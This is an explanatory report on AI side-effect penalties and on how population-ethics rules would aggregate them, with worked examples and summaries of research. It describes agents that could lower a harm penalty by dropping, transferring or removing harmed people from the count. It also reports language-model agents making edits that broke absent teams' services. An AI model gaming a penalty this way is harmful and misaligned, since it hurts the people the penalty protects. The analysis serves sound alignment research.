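# Critical-level and other variable-population welfare rules as ways to add up an AI's side-effect penalty

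## What is a side-effect penalty, and why does it matter who is counted?

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's task reward when its actions leave other people worse off than they would have been under some baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. The idea comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A robot that earns reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its path. Designers can't list in advance everything a robot might damage, so researchers have looked for a general penalty that covers damage of any kind.

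When the damage falls on several people, the penalty needs an aggregator, a rule that combines their losses into one number. The obvious choices are summing and averaging. For a fixed group, these differ only by a constant factor, which the designer can absorb into the weight on the penalty. The choice matters when the agent can affect who belongs to the group. People are born, die, move away, walk out of a sensor's range or close an account. If the penalty covers only those present at the end, the agent can sometimes lower it by changing who is in the group.

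Social choice theory studies how to combine individual interests into a collective ranking. Its variable-population rules rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One such rule, critical-level utilitarianism, sets a welfare level (the critical level) at which an extra person makes the outcome neither better nor worse. No published side-effect penalty appears to use a variable-population rule, so whether these rules carry over to penalties is an open question, and the derivations in this report that apply them are original.

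### Reward, value and baseline

Reinforcement learning models the world as a set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The value function of a policy $\pi$ gives, for each state, the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it follows $\pi$, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$:

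$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

Value is the reward expected over all the remaining steps, rather than the reward for a single step. A designer who guesses what another person wants can write down that person's value function too, and use it as a stand-in for how well the person will fare.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the penalty the general form "task reward minus weight times deviation from the baseline". At each step the agent receives

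$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and $\beta$ is the weight. The weight is what separates side effects from intended ones. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and the large reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. An agent that saves two seconds by walking through a vase gains little, and there the penalty should win.

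The choice of baseline matters a good deal. If the agent compares the present with the state in which it started, the penalty covers every irreversible change, including changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world of a sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer and the agent takes it off the belt so that nobody can eat it. They call this interference.

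An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing from the beginning, removes that incentive because the customer eats in the baseline too. But it creates a different problem in another grid world, where the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so every further step with it intact counts as a deviation, and the agent puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and they avoid it with a stepwise inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action.

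The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed effects. A vase that the agent drops from a high-rise, for example, is still whole one step later. Designers therefore add forecasts of delayed effects, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case that the forecasts miss. An agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They recommend returning to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. They also stress that a baseline describes what happens by default, which may be bad. It is used to filter out bad outcomes that the agent did not cause.

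For the deviation measure, the 2018 paper offers a family that covers most later proposals:

$$d(s; s') = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over sources of value, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ determines which differences count. If $f(z) = \max(z, 0)$, only falls in value count, and if $f(z) = |z|$, every change does. When the sources of value are people, the first choice of $f$ gives each person's loss. The weights then determine how the losses are aggregated, with $w_x = 1$ giving their sum and $w_x = 1/n$ their average over $n$ people.

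In the early penalties, however, the sources of value were states the agent could reach or tasks it could still perform, rather than people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the futures these methods protect are the agent's own options. Attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards, is in 2026 mainly a method for others to build on. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) object that it requires optimal value functions for all those rewards, has no principled way to set the penalty's weight and guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. Their successor method sums the absolute deviations from a baseline action over many evaluators of any kind, and adjusts the weight during operation, raising it after failures and lowering it after safe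 actions.

### Rewards that take in other people

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, moved the measure from the agent's abilities to other people's prospects. They start from a remark by Dario Amodei and colleagues in 2016 that a side effect which everyone likes needs no avoiding, so that the real concern is harm to others. In their basic set-up one agent finishes its task and then others act in the world that it leaves behind. The agent does not know for certain who they are or what they want. It has a finite set of possible value functions $V$ and a probability $\mathsf{P}(V)$ for each. When it reaches a terminal state $s'$, it receives

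$$\alpha_1 \cdot r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \cdot \alpha_2 \sum_{V} \mathsf{P}(V) \cdot V(s')$$

and before that only the first term. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the agent's own reward and the others' future count. With $\alpha_2 = 0$ the agent is indifferent to everyone else.

The second term is an expected value, and because probabilities add up to one, it behaves like an average. Alamdari and colleagues leave open what the value functions stand for. Each may belong to a different person, all of them may be guesses about one person, or each may already combine many people. Averaging is harmless when the functions are guesses about one unknown successor, but when each belongs to a different person, adding a person reduces the weight given to the others.

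Two variants change the aggregator. The worst-case version replaces the expected value with $\min_V V(s')$, the lowest value among all functions that have a positive probability, which suits a designer who fears rare disasters. The other variant gives no credit for improvements. It compares the final state with the initial state $s_0$ and uses

$$\sum_V \mathsf{P}(V) \cdot \min\big(V(s'), V(s_0)\big)$$

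Since $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$ equals $V(s_0) - \max(0, V(s_0) - V(s'))$, this is a constant minus the expected loss. So for a fixed set of value functions, it amounts to a side-effect penalty with the starting state as its baseline. If the set can change, the constant can change too. Alamdari and colleagues also caution that the best policy may still cause harm and then do just enough good to make up for it.

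The three versions can lead to quite different choices in a toy example. Several agents enter a room one after another to play with a doll, and each does worse the more steps it takes. The first agent decides where to leave the doll. If it uses the expected value, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. If it uses the worst case, it minimises the distance for whoever has farthest to walk. If it gets no credit for improvements, it leaves the doll where it found it, because any move would make things worse for agent 6.

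Alamdari and colleagues also give a version that names the people concerned. It has a list of agents $i = 1, \dots, n$, with the acting agent as number 1, and a separate coefficient $\alpha_i$ for each. Write $\bar V_i(s')$ for the expected value of the final state to agent $i$, taken over the value functions that this agent might have. On finishing, the acting agent receives

$$\alpha_1 \, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \, \bar V_i(s')$$

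The formula does not divide the sum by $n$, so it gives a weighted total. A related formula instead takes the minimum over the agents, following the "maximin" idea that a society does as well as its worst-off member.

Their garden example shows most clearly what a coefficient can do. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner, agent 2, loses 20 whenever someone walks through. With $\alpha_2 = 0$, the acting agent walks through the garden. With $\alpha_2 = 1$, it takes the longer way round. With $\alpha_2 = 10$, it accepts a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forces agent 3 to take the long way too. Setting an agent's coefficient to zero, as the designer did here, amounts to leaving that agent out of the count, and it changes how the acting agent behaves.

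The formulas so far apply when others act later. For agents who act at the same time, Alamdari and colleagues add a weighted share of the others' expected rewards at every step. They tested this in Craft-World, a Minecraft-style grid world where two agents must each make a box, which requires wood, a hammer and entry to a factory that has only one key. The second agent followed a fixed policy while the first learned with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and varying $\alpha_2$, and three patterns of behaviour emerged.

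| Weight on the second agent ($\alpha_2$) | What the acting agent does | Acting agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011… | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 0.011… and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the acting agent's reward by 1 and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the second agent go first lowers the acting agent's reward by 8 and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the coefficient exceeds 1, meaning that the second agent counts for more than the first. A very small coefficient therefore secures most of the benefit, and raising it further only affects who has to wait.

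The sum included both agents throughout, which matters because every reward in the table is negative. With $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, returning the key scores −25 − 16.5 = −41.5, and keeping it scores −24 − 61.5 = −85.5. If the acting agent could also take the key and remove the second agent from the sum, an option the experiment did not include, it would score −24, which is better than either.

Alamdari and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but they list three other drawbacks. Different agents may earn rewards on very different scales, which the coefficients can correct only roughly. A realistic distribution over value functions is hard to obtain. In some environments, the agent does best by never finishing its task.

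### Which aggregators later work uses

Averages are common in later work, though not always averages over people. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, give an agent $N$ random reward functions and let it learn a value $Q_i$ for each. Their penalty compares an action $a$ with doing nothing, $\varnothing$, and averages the negative changes:

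$$R_{nse}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|\min\big(0,\; Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big)\big|$$

The average covers imagined goals of the agent itself. A separate "empathy" term accounts for the other person by averaging all changes, good and bad, from that person's position in the grid. The total reward subtracts the penalty and adds the empathy term, each with its own weight.

Their test environment follows the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child inside it. In the simplest layout with a trapped person, an agent trained on the task reward alone rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes, apparently by accident, because the vat stood on its shortest path. With the penalty added, the agent walked around the vat and the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. The person is also in the vat in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, so leaving them there produces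 no loss. Adding the empathy term raised the rescue rate to 99.8%.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps the general form. It subtracts $\beta$ times a harm rate from the outcome, and the harm rate compares the chosen action with a reference action.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) comes closer to the question of who belongs in the sum. It combines the power of all humans into one number for an AI system to protect. Under two of its axioms, the number rises strictly with each person's power and stays the same when an "all powerful" human is added. Together, these axioms imply that adding a person with any finite amount of power lowers the number, since that person has less power than someone whose addition would leave it unchanged. Other things equal, an agent that tries to raise this number and can influence births therefore has a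 reason to prevent them.

### A penalty on language-model agents

All the experiments above took place in small grid worlds. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, October 2026) tried a side-effect penalty on agents that run on large language models. Two agents work in a shared code repository, each with its own task and files. When one needs a change in the other's file, it has to ask a reviewer, who is unavailable. The file's owner can still make the change as a favour, outside the official procedure.

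Other teams, who take no part in the conversation, run services that depend on the same files. In "trap" tasks, the obvious edit breaks one of these services, but a more careful edit would serve the requester just as well. In one such task, an agent needs larger pages of data. Raising the global page limit from 100 to 1,000 changes it for every team, while a separate setting changes it only for that agent's service.

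Without a penalty, 43.9% of the completed favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. Choudhury and colleagues then added a penalty to the scoring rule in the prompt. Agents still earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed, but everyone in the channel now lost 10 points for each of an absent team's tests that failed. The agents also saw a running record of these losses. The share of completed favours that did harm fell to 24.1%.

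Cooperation also fell, with the share of tasks with a completed favour and the requesters' success rate each dropping by 7 percentage points, the former from 77.5% to 70.5%. In one matched pair of runs, the owner without the penalty granted a harmless favour by extending log retention for a single service. With the penalty, it endorsed the same proposal but did not make the edit, so the requester kept asking an administrator who never answered.

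Each condition covered 20 runs of 10 trap tasks with a single model, GPT-6-Luna. With the penalty, harmful favours halved from 68 to 34 and harmless ones rose from 87 to 107, so the total fell from 155 to 141. The penalty's downside therefore looks milder than the fall in the favour rate suggests, though a requester whose task fails is unlikely to agree.

Feedback without any loss of points did about as well as the penalty. Agents who received a report on which absent-team tests had failed, and whose edits were responsible, did harm in 25.5% of their favours. With a more precise report, which traced the failure to the exact item in the file, the figure was 20.7%. Favours became more frequent under both reports, at 82.5% and 87.0% of tasks. The precise report led to a smaller share of harmful favours than the penalty, but the penalty led to fewer harmful favours in total, 34 against 36, because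 agents did fewer favours under it. A difference of two favours in 200 tasks is well within chance, but a rate and a total can rank two methods differently whenever the number of cases varies.

The points existed only in the prompt, so the result concerns how a model responds to a stated rule, not what it would learn from training on one. The experiment supports the view that a penalty can protect absent people who stay on the list, but the agents couldn't change whose tests ran, so it could not have revealed an incentive to shorten the list.

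### Ada, Ben, Cy and Di

A small invented example isolates that incentive. Welfare runs from −5 to 10, with zero neutral for the person concerned. In the baseline Ada has 8, Ben has 5 and Cy has 1. The agent may harm someone, drop someone from the count, or add a newcomer, Di. Write $b_i$ for a person's welfare in the baseline and $w_i$ for welfare in the actual outcome. The penalty is a plain sum of losses over the people whom it counts in the outcome:

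$$\text{penalty} = \sum_{i} \max(0,\; b_i - w_i)$$

Suppose the agent can do its task by a slow route that harms nobody and earns a task reward of 2, or by a shortcut that takes Ben from 5 to 2 and earns a task reward of 4. The weight $\beta$ is 1.

| What the agent does | Ada | Ben | Cy | Sum of losses | Task reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
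| Shortcut, then drops Ben | 8 | not in the count | 1 | 0 | 4 |

As long as Ben is counted in the sum, the penalty works and the agent takes the slow route. Once the agent can drop him, the shortcut becomes the best option by a wide margin. Raising the weight $\beta$ does not help. At $\beta = 10$, the shortcut scores −26 with Ben counted but still scores 4 with him dropped, because the weight then multiplies zero. The gain from dropping a person is $\beta$ times that person's loss, so the agent gains most by dropping the people it has harmed most. If the shortcut had lowered Ben to −5, the gain from dropping him would be $10\beta$, compared with $3\beta$ in the table.

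An AI can drop Ben from the count without killing him. If the penalty covers the current residents of a care home, transferring him to another home is enough.

An average has the same defect, and it also falls when the agent adds unaffected people to the count. Ben's loss of 3 averages 1 per person among three people, but only 0.75 when Di is added. With equal coefficients, the worst-off rule of Alamdari and colleagues has a different defect. It doesn't penalize the agent for Ben's loss, because Cy's welfare of 1 is the lowest both before and after the shortcut. Dropping Cy, whom nobody has harmed, raises the minimum.

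The natural repair is to fix the list at the baseline and keep Ben on it whatever happens to him. The designer then has to assign a welfare number to a person who is no longer there. If that number is above 2, removing Ben from the population still lowers the agent's penalty for harming him. If it is below 2, removing him raises the penalty. Di is not on this list, so the penalty is the same whether she lives at a welfare of −5 or 10.

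## How do the main rules rank populations of different sizes?

Variable-population rules rank whole outcomes by the welfare of everyone who exists in each one. They don't use a fixed list of people or compare anyone with a baseline. A typical question in this field, from Bossert, Cato and Kamaga's *Population ethics with thresholds*, is how to evaluate a policy that leads to a million additional people.

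Each rule uses a value function to turn the welfare levels $w_1, \dots, w_n$ of the $n$ people in an outcome into one number, and it ranks outcomes with higher numbers as better. Welfare here means lifetime welfare, or how well a person's whole life goes, so "without Cy" means that Cy never lives, not that he dies early.

The change in value from adding one person at welfare $w$, with everyone else unaffected, shows the incentive a rule creates. The critical level is the welfare at which adding the person leaves the value unchanged, and *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) notes that it can vary from one population to another. Removing a person therefore changes the value by exactly as much as raising that person to the critical level.

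Social choice theorists use value functions only to rank outcomes, so any function that gives the same ranking works equally well. A penalty's effect also depends on the size of the differences in value between outcomes, because the agent weighs them against its task reward. The incentives worked out below for Ada, Ben, Cy and Di are original calculations.

### Total and average

Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare. With $\bar w$ for the average,

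$$V = \sum_i w_i = n\bar w, \qquad \text{value of adding a person at } w: \; w$$

Total utilitarianism holds that adding a life worth living makes the world better. Its critical level is zero, so an agent gains by adding anyone whose life is good for them and by removing anyone whose life is bad for them. Ada, Ben and Cy have welfare levels of 8, 5 and 1, for a total of 14. Removing Cy would lower the total to 13, so the agent does not gain by removing him. Ben is less protected, because the shortcut that lowers his welfare by 3 leaves the total unchanged if the agent also brings Di into existence at 3.

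The best-known objection is the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives some much larger population of lives barely worth living is better. Average utilitarianism avoids it by giving no weight to numbers as such:

$$V = \bar w, \qquad \text{value of adding a person at } w: \; \frac{w - \bar w}{n+1}$$

The critical level is now the average welfare of the people already there. Removing Cy raises the average from 4.67 to 6.5, so the agent gains as much from removing him as from raising his welfare from 1 to 6.5. Adding Di at 3 instead lowers the average from 4.67 to 4.25. Because of the division by $n+1$, one person's effect on the average shrinks as the population grows, so a penalty weight that protects each resident of a small care home would hardly protect anyone in a city.

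When most people are badly off, the average rule can favour creating bad lives. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, consider two people with welfare levels of 6 and −14. Their average is −4, so adding a third person at −2 counts as an improvement, although her life is bad for her. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe average utilitarianism as often discussed but rarely endorsed. To show how little weight it gives to the number of people, they consider a world of ten billion people at welfare 1. The average rule ranks raising them all to 2 above adding any number of new people at 1.5.

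### Between total and average

Some philosophers wanted a compromise. If only ten people will ever live, writes Greaves, in *Population axiology*, another good life perhaps seems more worthwhile than if there are already 100 billion. In 1983 Thomas Hurka suggested a rule that resembles the total for small populations and the average for large ones. Such rules go by the name of variable-value views, and many of them belong to the number-dampened family, which Ng proposed in 1986:

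$$V = f(n)\,\bar w$$

The function $f$ is positive. Setting $f(n) = n$ gives the total and a constant $f$ gives the average. The value of adding a person at $w$ is

$$\frac{f(n+1)}{n+1}\Big(w - h(n)\,\bar w\Big), \qquad h(n) = \frac{(n+1)f(n) - n f(n+1)}{f(n+1)}$$

so the critical level is a multiple $h(n)$ of the current average.

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate this with an $f$ that takes the values 1, 2 and 2.6 for one, two and three people, and 3 for any larger number. The critical level is then 0, 0.31 and 0.47 times the average for one, two and three people, and equals the average from four people on. For Ada and Ben alone, whose average is 6.5, the critical level is 2. Cy's welfare of 1 is below that, so the agent gains by removing him, as it would under the average rule. With all three present, the critical level is about 2.2, so the agent also gains by adding Di, whose welfare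 is 3, as it would under the total rule. A compromise between two rules can therefore give the agent one rule's incentive to remove people and the other's incentive to add them.

### Critical-level utilitarianism

The critical-level family goes back to Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*. Its simplest member keeps the sum but moves the point from which each life counts as a gain:

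$$V = \sum_i (w_i - c) = n(\bar w - c), \qquad \text{value of adding a person at } w: \; w - c$$

Greaves defines a person's contributive value as the amount by which their existence raises the value of an outcome when everyone else is unaffected. Under a critical-level rule, this depends only on the person's own welfare, as it does under the total rule, which is the special case $c = 0$. A positive $c$ is meant to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Lives with welfare between zero and $c$ are worth living, but each one lowers the value of the outcome, so no number of them can outweigh a population of excellent lives. However, a positive $c$ leads to the sadistic conclusion that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones.

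The rule is neutral only at $c$. It favours adding people above that level and removing people below it. With $c = 2$, Ada contributes 6, Ben 3 and Cy −1, for a value of 8. Removing Cy raises the value to 9, and so does keeping him and adding Di at 3. An agent that maximised this value would therefore gain as much from removing Cy, whose life is worth living, as from creating Di, whose life is somewhat better, and it would do best by doing both. It could also offset Ben's loss of 3 by adding one person at 5, or three at 3.

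The full class that Blackorby and Donaldson described is critical-level generalized utilitarianism, which first transforms welfare by a continuous, increasing function $g$:

$$V = \sum_i \big(g(w_i) - g(c)\big), \qquad \text{value of adding a person at } w: \; g(w) - g(c)$$

If $g$ is strictly concave, meaning that its slope falls as welfare rises, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The neutral level stays at $c$, but the size of the incentives changes. For example, if $g$ leaves positive welfare as it is and doubles negative welfare, and $c = 2$, then removing a person at −5 gains 12, compared with 7 under the plain rule. Giving priority to the worst off therefore increases the value of removing them by as much as it increases the value of lifting them to the critical level.

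### Discounting by rank

Under every rule so far except the average and some of its relatives, a large enough number of newcomers can outweigh anything else. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, put a limit on this by weighting people by rank. They line everyone up from worst off to best off, write $w_{[r]}$ for the welfare of the person in place $r$, and multiply the contribution of each place by a further factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

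$$V = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \delta^r \big(g(w_{[r]}) - g(c)\big)$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, $c = 2$ and no transformation of welfare, one person with welfare 5 has a value of 1.5. A population of any size in which everyone has welfare 3 has a value below 1. Under plain critical-level utilitarianism, four people at 3 are better than one at 5.

A rule that discounts by rank can favor inequality if it starts with the best off. Greaves describes a rule by Theodore Sider that does this among people with positive welfare. If Jim has 100 and Bob has 20, moving 40 from Jim to Bob makes the outcome worse under that rule. Sider offered it only to show that a rule could avoid the repugnant conclusion without ever counting an extra good life as making things worse.

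A newcomer who enters at place $k$ pushes everyone better off one place up the line, which shrinks their weights. The value of adding that person is therefore

$$\delta^k\big(g(w) - g(c)\big) - (1-\delta)\sum_{r=k}^{n} \delta^r\big(g(w_{[r]}) - g(c)\big)$$

In the example with $\delta = 0.5$, Cy, Ben and Ada contribute −0.5, 0.75 and 0.75, for a value of 1. Di at 3 would enter in second place and contribute 0.25, but Ben's and Ada's contributions would halve, and the value would fall to 0.5. Di would need a welfare of 5 to leave the value unchanged. With $\delta = 0.9$, she would need only 2.84.

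Asheim and Zuber prove that the critical level is $c$ if nobody has more than $c$, and otherwise lies somewhere between $c$ and the welfare of the best-off person. The rule turns into critical-level generalized utilitarianism as $\delta$ approaches 1, and into a version of leximin as $\delta$ approaches 0. This version compares the worst-off people first and, if they tie, the next worst off.

| Rule | Ada, Ben and Cy | Without Cy | With Di at 3 |
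|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 | 13 | 17 |
| Average | 4.67 | 6.5 | 4.25 |
| Number-dampened, with the $f$ above | 12.13 | 13 | 12.75 |
| Critical-level, $c = 2$ | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Rank-discounted, $c = 2$, $\delta = 0.5$ | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |

Only the total rule protects Cy, whose life is worth living. The critical-level rule would also protect him if $c$ were below 1, but no positive $c$ protects everyone whose life is worth living.

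### Rules whose critical level changes

Number-sensitive critical-level utilitarianism, one of several further variants that Blackorby and colleagues survey, has a separate critical level $c_n$ for each population size $n$. Its value function is $\sum_i (w_i - c_{i-1})$, so adding a person at welfare $w$ to a population of $n$ is worth $w - c_n$. A designer could set the levels so that adding the first few people raises the value and adding more at the same welfare lowers it. Blackorby and colleagues object that such rules give moral significance to particular numbers of people, and that it is hard to choose those numbers without considering how many people the solar system could support.

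Restricted critical-level utilitarianism, which they introduce, switches between three formulas according to the average:

$$V = \begin{cases} n(\bar w - c) & \text{if } \bar w > c \\ \bar w / c - 1 & \text{if } 0 < \bar w \le c \\ n\bar w - 1 & \text{if } \bar w \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, the critical level is $c$ in a well-off population, the average welfare in a middling one and zero in a badly-off one. It agrees with the plain critical-level rule for Ada, Ben and Cy, whose average is well above 2. The two rules differ in poor populations, where this one never rewards adding a bad life and also avoids the sadistic conclusion. But an agent that raises or lowers the average far enough also changes the incentive to add or remove everyone else.

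In 2000, Hurka proposed a similar restriction for the number-dampened family, using $f(n)\bar w$ when the average is positive and the total when it is not. This stops the average rule from favouring the person at −2 in the earlier example.

### The effect of counting unaffected people

The average and critical-level rules look quite different, but Tarsney and Thomas prove that they come together when most people are unaffected by the choice. Suppose that a large background population with average welfare $c$ exists either way. For any two outcomes that differ only in a smaller group, the average rule then agrees with every strict preference of critical-level utilitarianism with critical level $c$, once the background is large enough. They prove the same for variable-value views, and for the average they give the size needed. If critical-level utilitarianism ranks group $X$ above group $Y$,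 with values $V_c(X)$ and $V_c(Y)$, the background must contain more than

$$\frac{|X|\,V_c(Y) - |Y|\,V_c(X)}{V_c(X) - V_c(Y)}$$

people, where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the sizes of the two groups.

Very few extra people can be enough. Suppose $X$ is Ada, Ben, Cy and Di, with a critical-level value of 9, and $Y$ is the first three, with a value of 8. The formula gives $(4 \times 8 - 3 \times 9)/1 = 5$, so six neighbours with a welfare of 2 are sufficient. Adding Di lowers the average without the neighbours, but raises it from 2.89 to 2.90 if the penalty counts them too. If the neighbours instead form a large town with an average welfare of 6, the agent gains by removing Ben, whose welfare is 5, although it did not before. A designer who uses an average therefore also chooses a critical level, perhaps without noticing, by deciding whom to include.

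Tarsney and Thomas study a version of rank-discounting without a critical-level parameter. They find that when the background population is large and has a wide enough spread of welfare, the rule's critical level rises to the highest welfare in that population. Adding anyone worse off than the best-off person in the background population then often makes the outcome worse.

### An AI that controls the size of the population

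The examples so far change one person at a time. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI powerful enough to redistribute consumption freely and decide how many people there are. They ask what it would do if it sincerely maximised human welfare, added up in a particular way. This is a side question in a paper mainly about how much extinction risk a social planner should accept in return for faster economic growth. Their argument about objectives is theoretical, and they did not train or test any system.

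One paper predicts that an AI with a total objective, which the paper calls Benthamite, would create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living. With an average objective, which it calls Millian, the AI would prefer a small population, and the paper warns that this could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing". The average is taken at each moment, so people who die no longer count towards it. A third objective, named after John Rawls, depends only on the worst-off person and would lead the AI to equalise consumption.

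They place all three in a family with two parameters. At each moment the AI's objective is

$$N^{\nu}\, u\!\left(\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^{\,\mu}\Big]^{1/\mu}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $c_i$ is the consumption of person $i$ and $u$ turns consumption into welfare. The AI adds this up over time, with a discount for delay and for the chance of extinction. The parameter $\mu$, which is at most 1, sets the aversion to inequality, and $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on population size. The total has $\mu = 1$ and $\nu = 1$, the average has $\mu = 1$ and $\nu = 0$, and the Rawlsian objective has $\nu = 0$ with $\mu$ falling towards minus infinity.

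Read literally, the formula with $\mu = 1$ and $\nu = 0$ depends only on total consumption, so it gives the AI no reason to prefer a small population. It does give one if $u$ is applied to consumption per person. On that reading, with equal shares, the family is number-dampened with $f(N) = N^{\nu}$, and its critical level in a large population is close to $1 - \nu$ times average welfare. At $\nu = 0.5$, for example, the AI would gain by removing anyone with less than about half the average welfare.

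Asheim and Zuber analyse a simpler problem that helps to test these predictions, namely how many people should share a fixed supply of goods. Suppose 120 units are split equally, and a person who consumes $y$ units has welfare $1 - 1/y$, one of the welfare functions that Growiec and Prettner use. Welfare is zero at one unit, the subsistence level, and always stays below 1. The best population sizes, calculated for this report, are as follows.

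| Objective | People | Units each |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 60 | 2 |
| $\nu = 0.5$ | 40 | 3 |
| Critical-level, $c = 0.5$ | 30 | 4 |
| Rank-discounted, $c = 0$, $\delta = 0.9$ | 23 | 5.2 |
| Average | 1 | 120 |

The prediction about the average holds even in the extreme, since the average is highest with only one person left. The prediction about the total looks overstated, because each of the 60 people has half of the highest possible welfare, well above a life barely worth living. The repugnant conclusion compares populations without any limit on resources, whereas here each added person takes goods from everyone else, and past 60 people the others' losses exceed the newcomer's gain. Across the range of welfare functions in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the total is highest when each person gets between 2 and 3.3 times the subsistence level. A more sharply curved function would bring this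 amount closer to subsistence.

Whether the critical-level result seems reasonable depends on where the AI starts. If it creates a society from nothing, 30 comfortable people may seem a reasonable choice. If it instead takes charge of 60 people with two units of goods each, they are all at the critical level, so the value is zero. Removing half of them and sharing their goods among the rest raises the value to 7.5.

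### The incentive that each rule leaves

No formula in this group removes the problem. Suppose that adding a person at some level $c$ makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If nobody else is affected, adding the same person at a higher level is better than adding them at $c$, and so better than not adding them. Adding them at a lower level is worse. Any complete ranking that counts each person's gain as an improvement is therefore neutral at a single level, and an agent that follows it has a reason to add people above that level and remove people below it. For this reason, a critical range gives up completeness and leaves some additions unranked.

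| Rule | Level at which adding or removing a person changes nothing | Whom the agent gains by adding | Whom it gains by removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | anyone with a good life | anyone with a bad life |
| Average | average of the others | anyone above that average | anyone below it, including people with good lives |
| Number-dampened | a multiple of the others' average, which depends on $n$ | anyone above that multiple | anyone below it |
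| Critical-level | $c$ | anyone above $c$ | anyone below $c$ |
| Generalized critical-level, concave $g$ | $c$ | anyone above $c$, with smaller extra gains at the top | anyone below $c$, with larger extra gains at the bottom |
| Number-sensitive critical-level | $c_n$, set by the number of others | anyone above $c_n$ | anyone below $c_n$ |
| Restricted critical-level | $c$, the others' average or 0, depending on how well off they are | anyone above that level | anyone below it |
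| Rank-discounted critical-level | $c$ if none of the others exceeds it, otherwise between $c$ and the best-off person's welfare | only people above that higher level | anyone below it, including some above $c$ |

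## Why would a designer choose a critical-level rule?

The main advantage of a critical-level rule is that the agent can leave out of the calculation everyone its choice does not affect. Among rules that meet a few other modest conditions, only the critical-level family has this property. Like every complete ranking, a critical-level rule still gives the agent some reason to add and remove people, so avoiding those incentives is not a reason to choose it.

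### Leaving out unaffected people

Blackorby and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example about a family. A parent has a disabled child whose life will be neutral, with a welfare of 0, unless the parent spends more on the child's care. If the parent does, the parent's welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the money on that child, the parent's welfare is 6, the first child's is 0 and the second child's is 6. The only other person who has ever lived in the example is Euclid, who is long dead and whose welfare is the same either way.

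Under the average rule, whether the parent should have a second child depends on how Euclid's life went. If Euclid had a welfare of 4, the average is 5 with one child and 4 with two. If he had a welfare of −10, the average is 1/3 with one child and 1/2 with two. The parent should therefore have the second child if Euclid was miserable enough, which seems absurd.

Existence independence excludes this. Write $u$ and $v$ for the welfare levels of the affected people in two outcomes, and $w$ for those of people who exist and fare equally well in both. With $\succeq$ for "at least as good as", the condition is

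$$(u, w) \succeq (v, w) \iff u \succeq v$$

The ranking of two outcomes does not depend on how many unaffected people there are or on their welfare. A weaker condition, utility independence, lets the ranking depend on the number of unaffected people but not on their welfare. Same-number independence is weaker still and applies only when both outcomes contain the same number of people.

A number-sensitive rule can illustrate the difference between existence and utility independence. One such rule has a critical level of 0 for populations of up to three and 9 for larger ones. This rule favours two children over one whatever Euclid's welfare was, but it favours one child if a historian discovers that Euclid had a twin. The table below extends the example to other rules, and the calculations are original.

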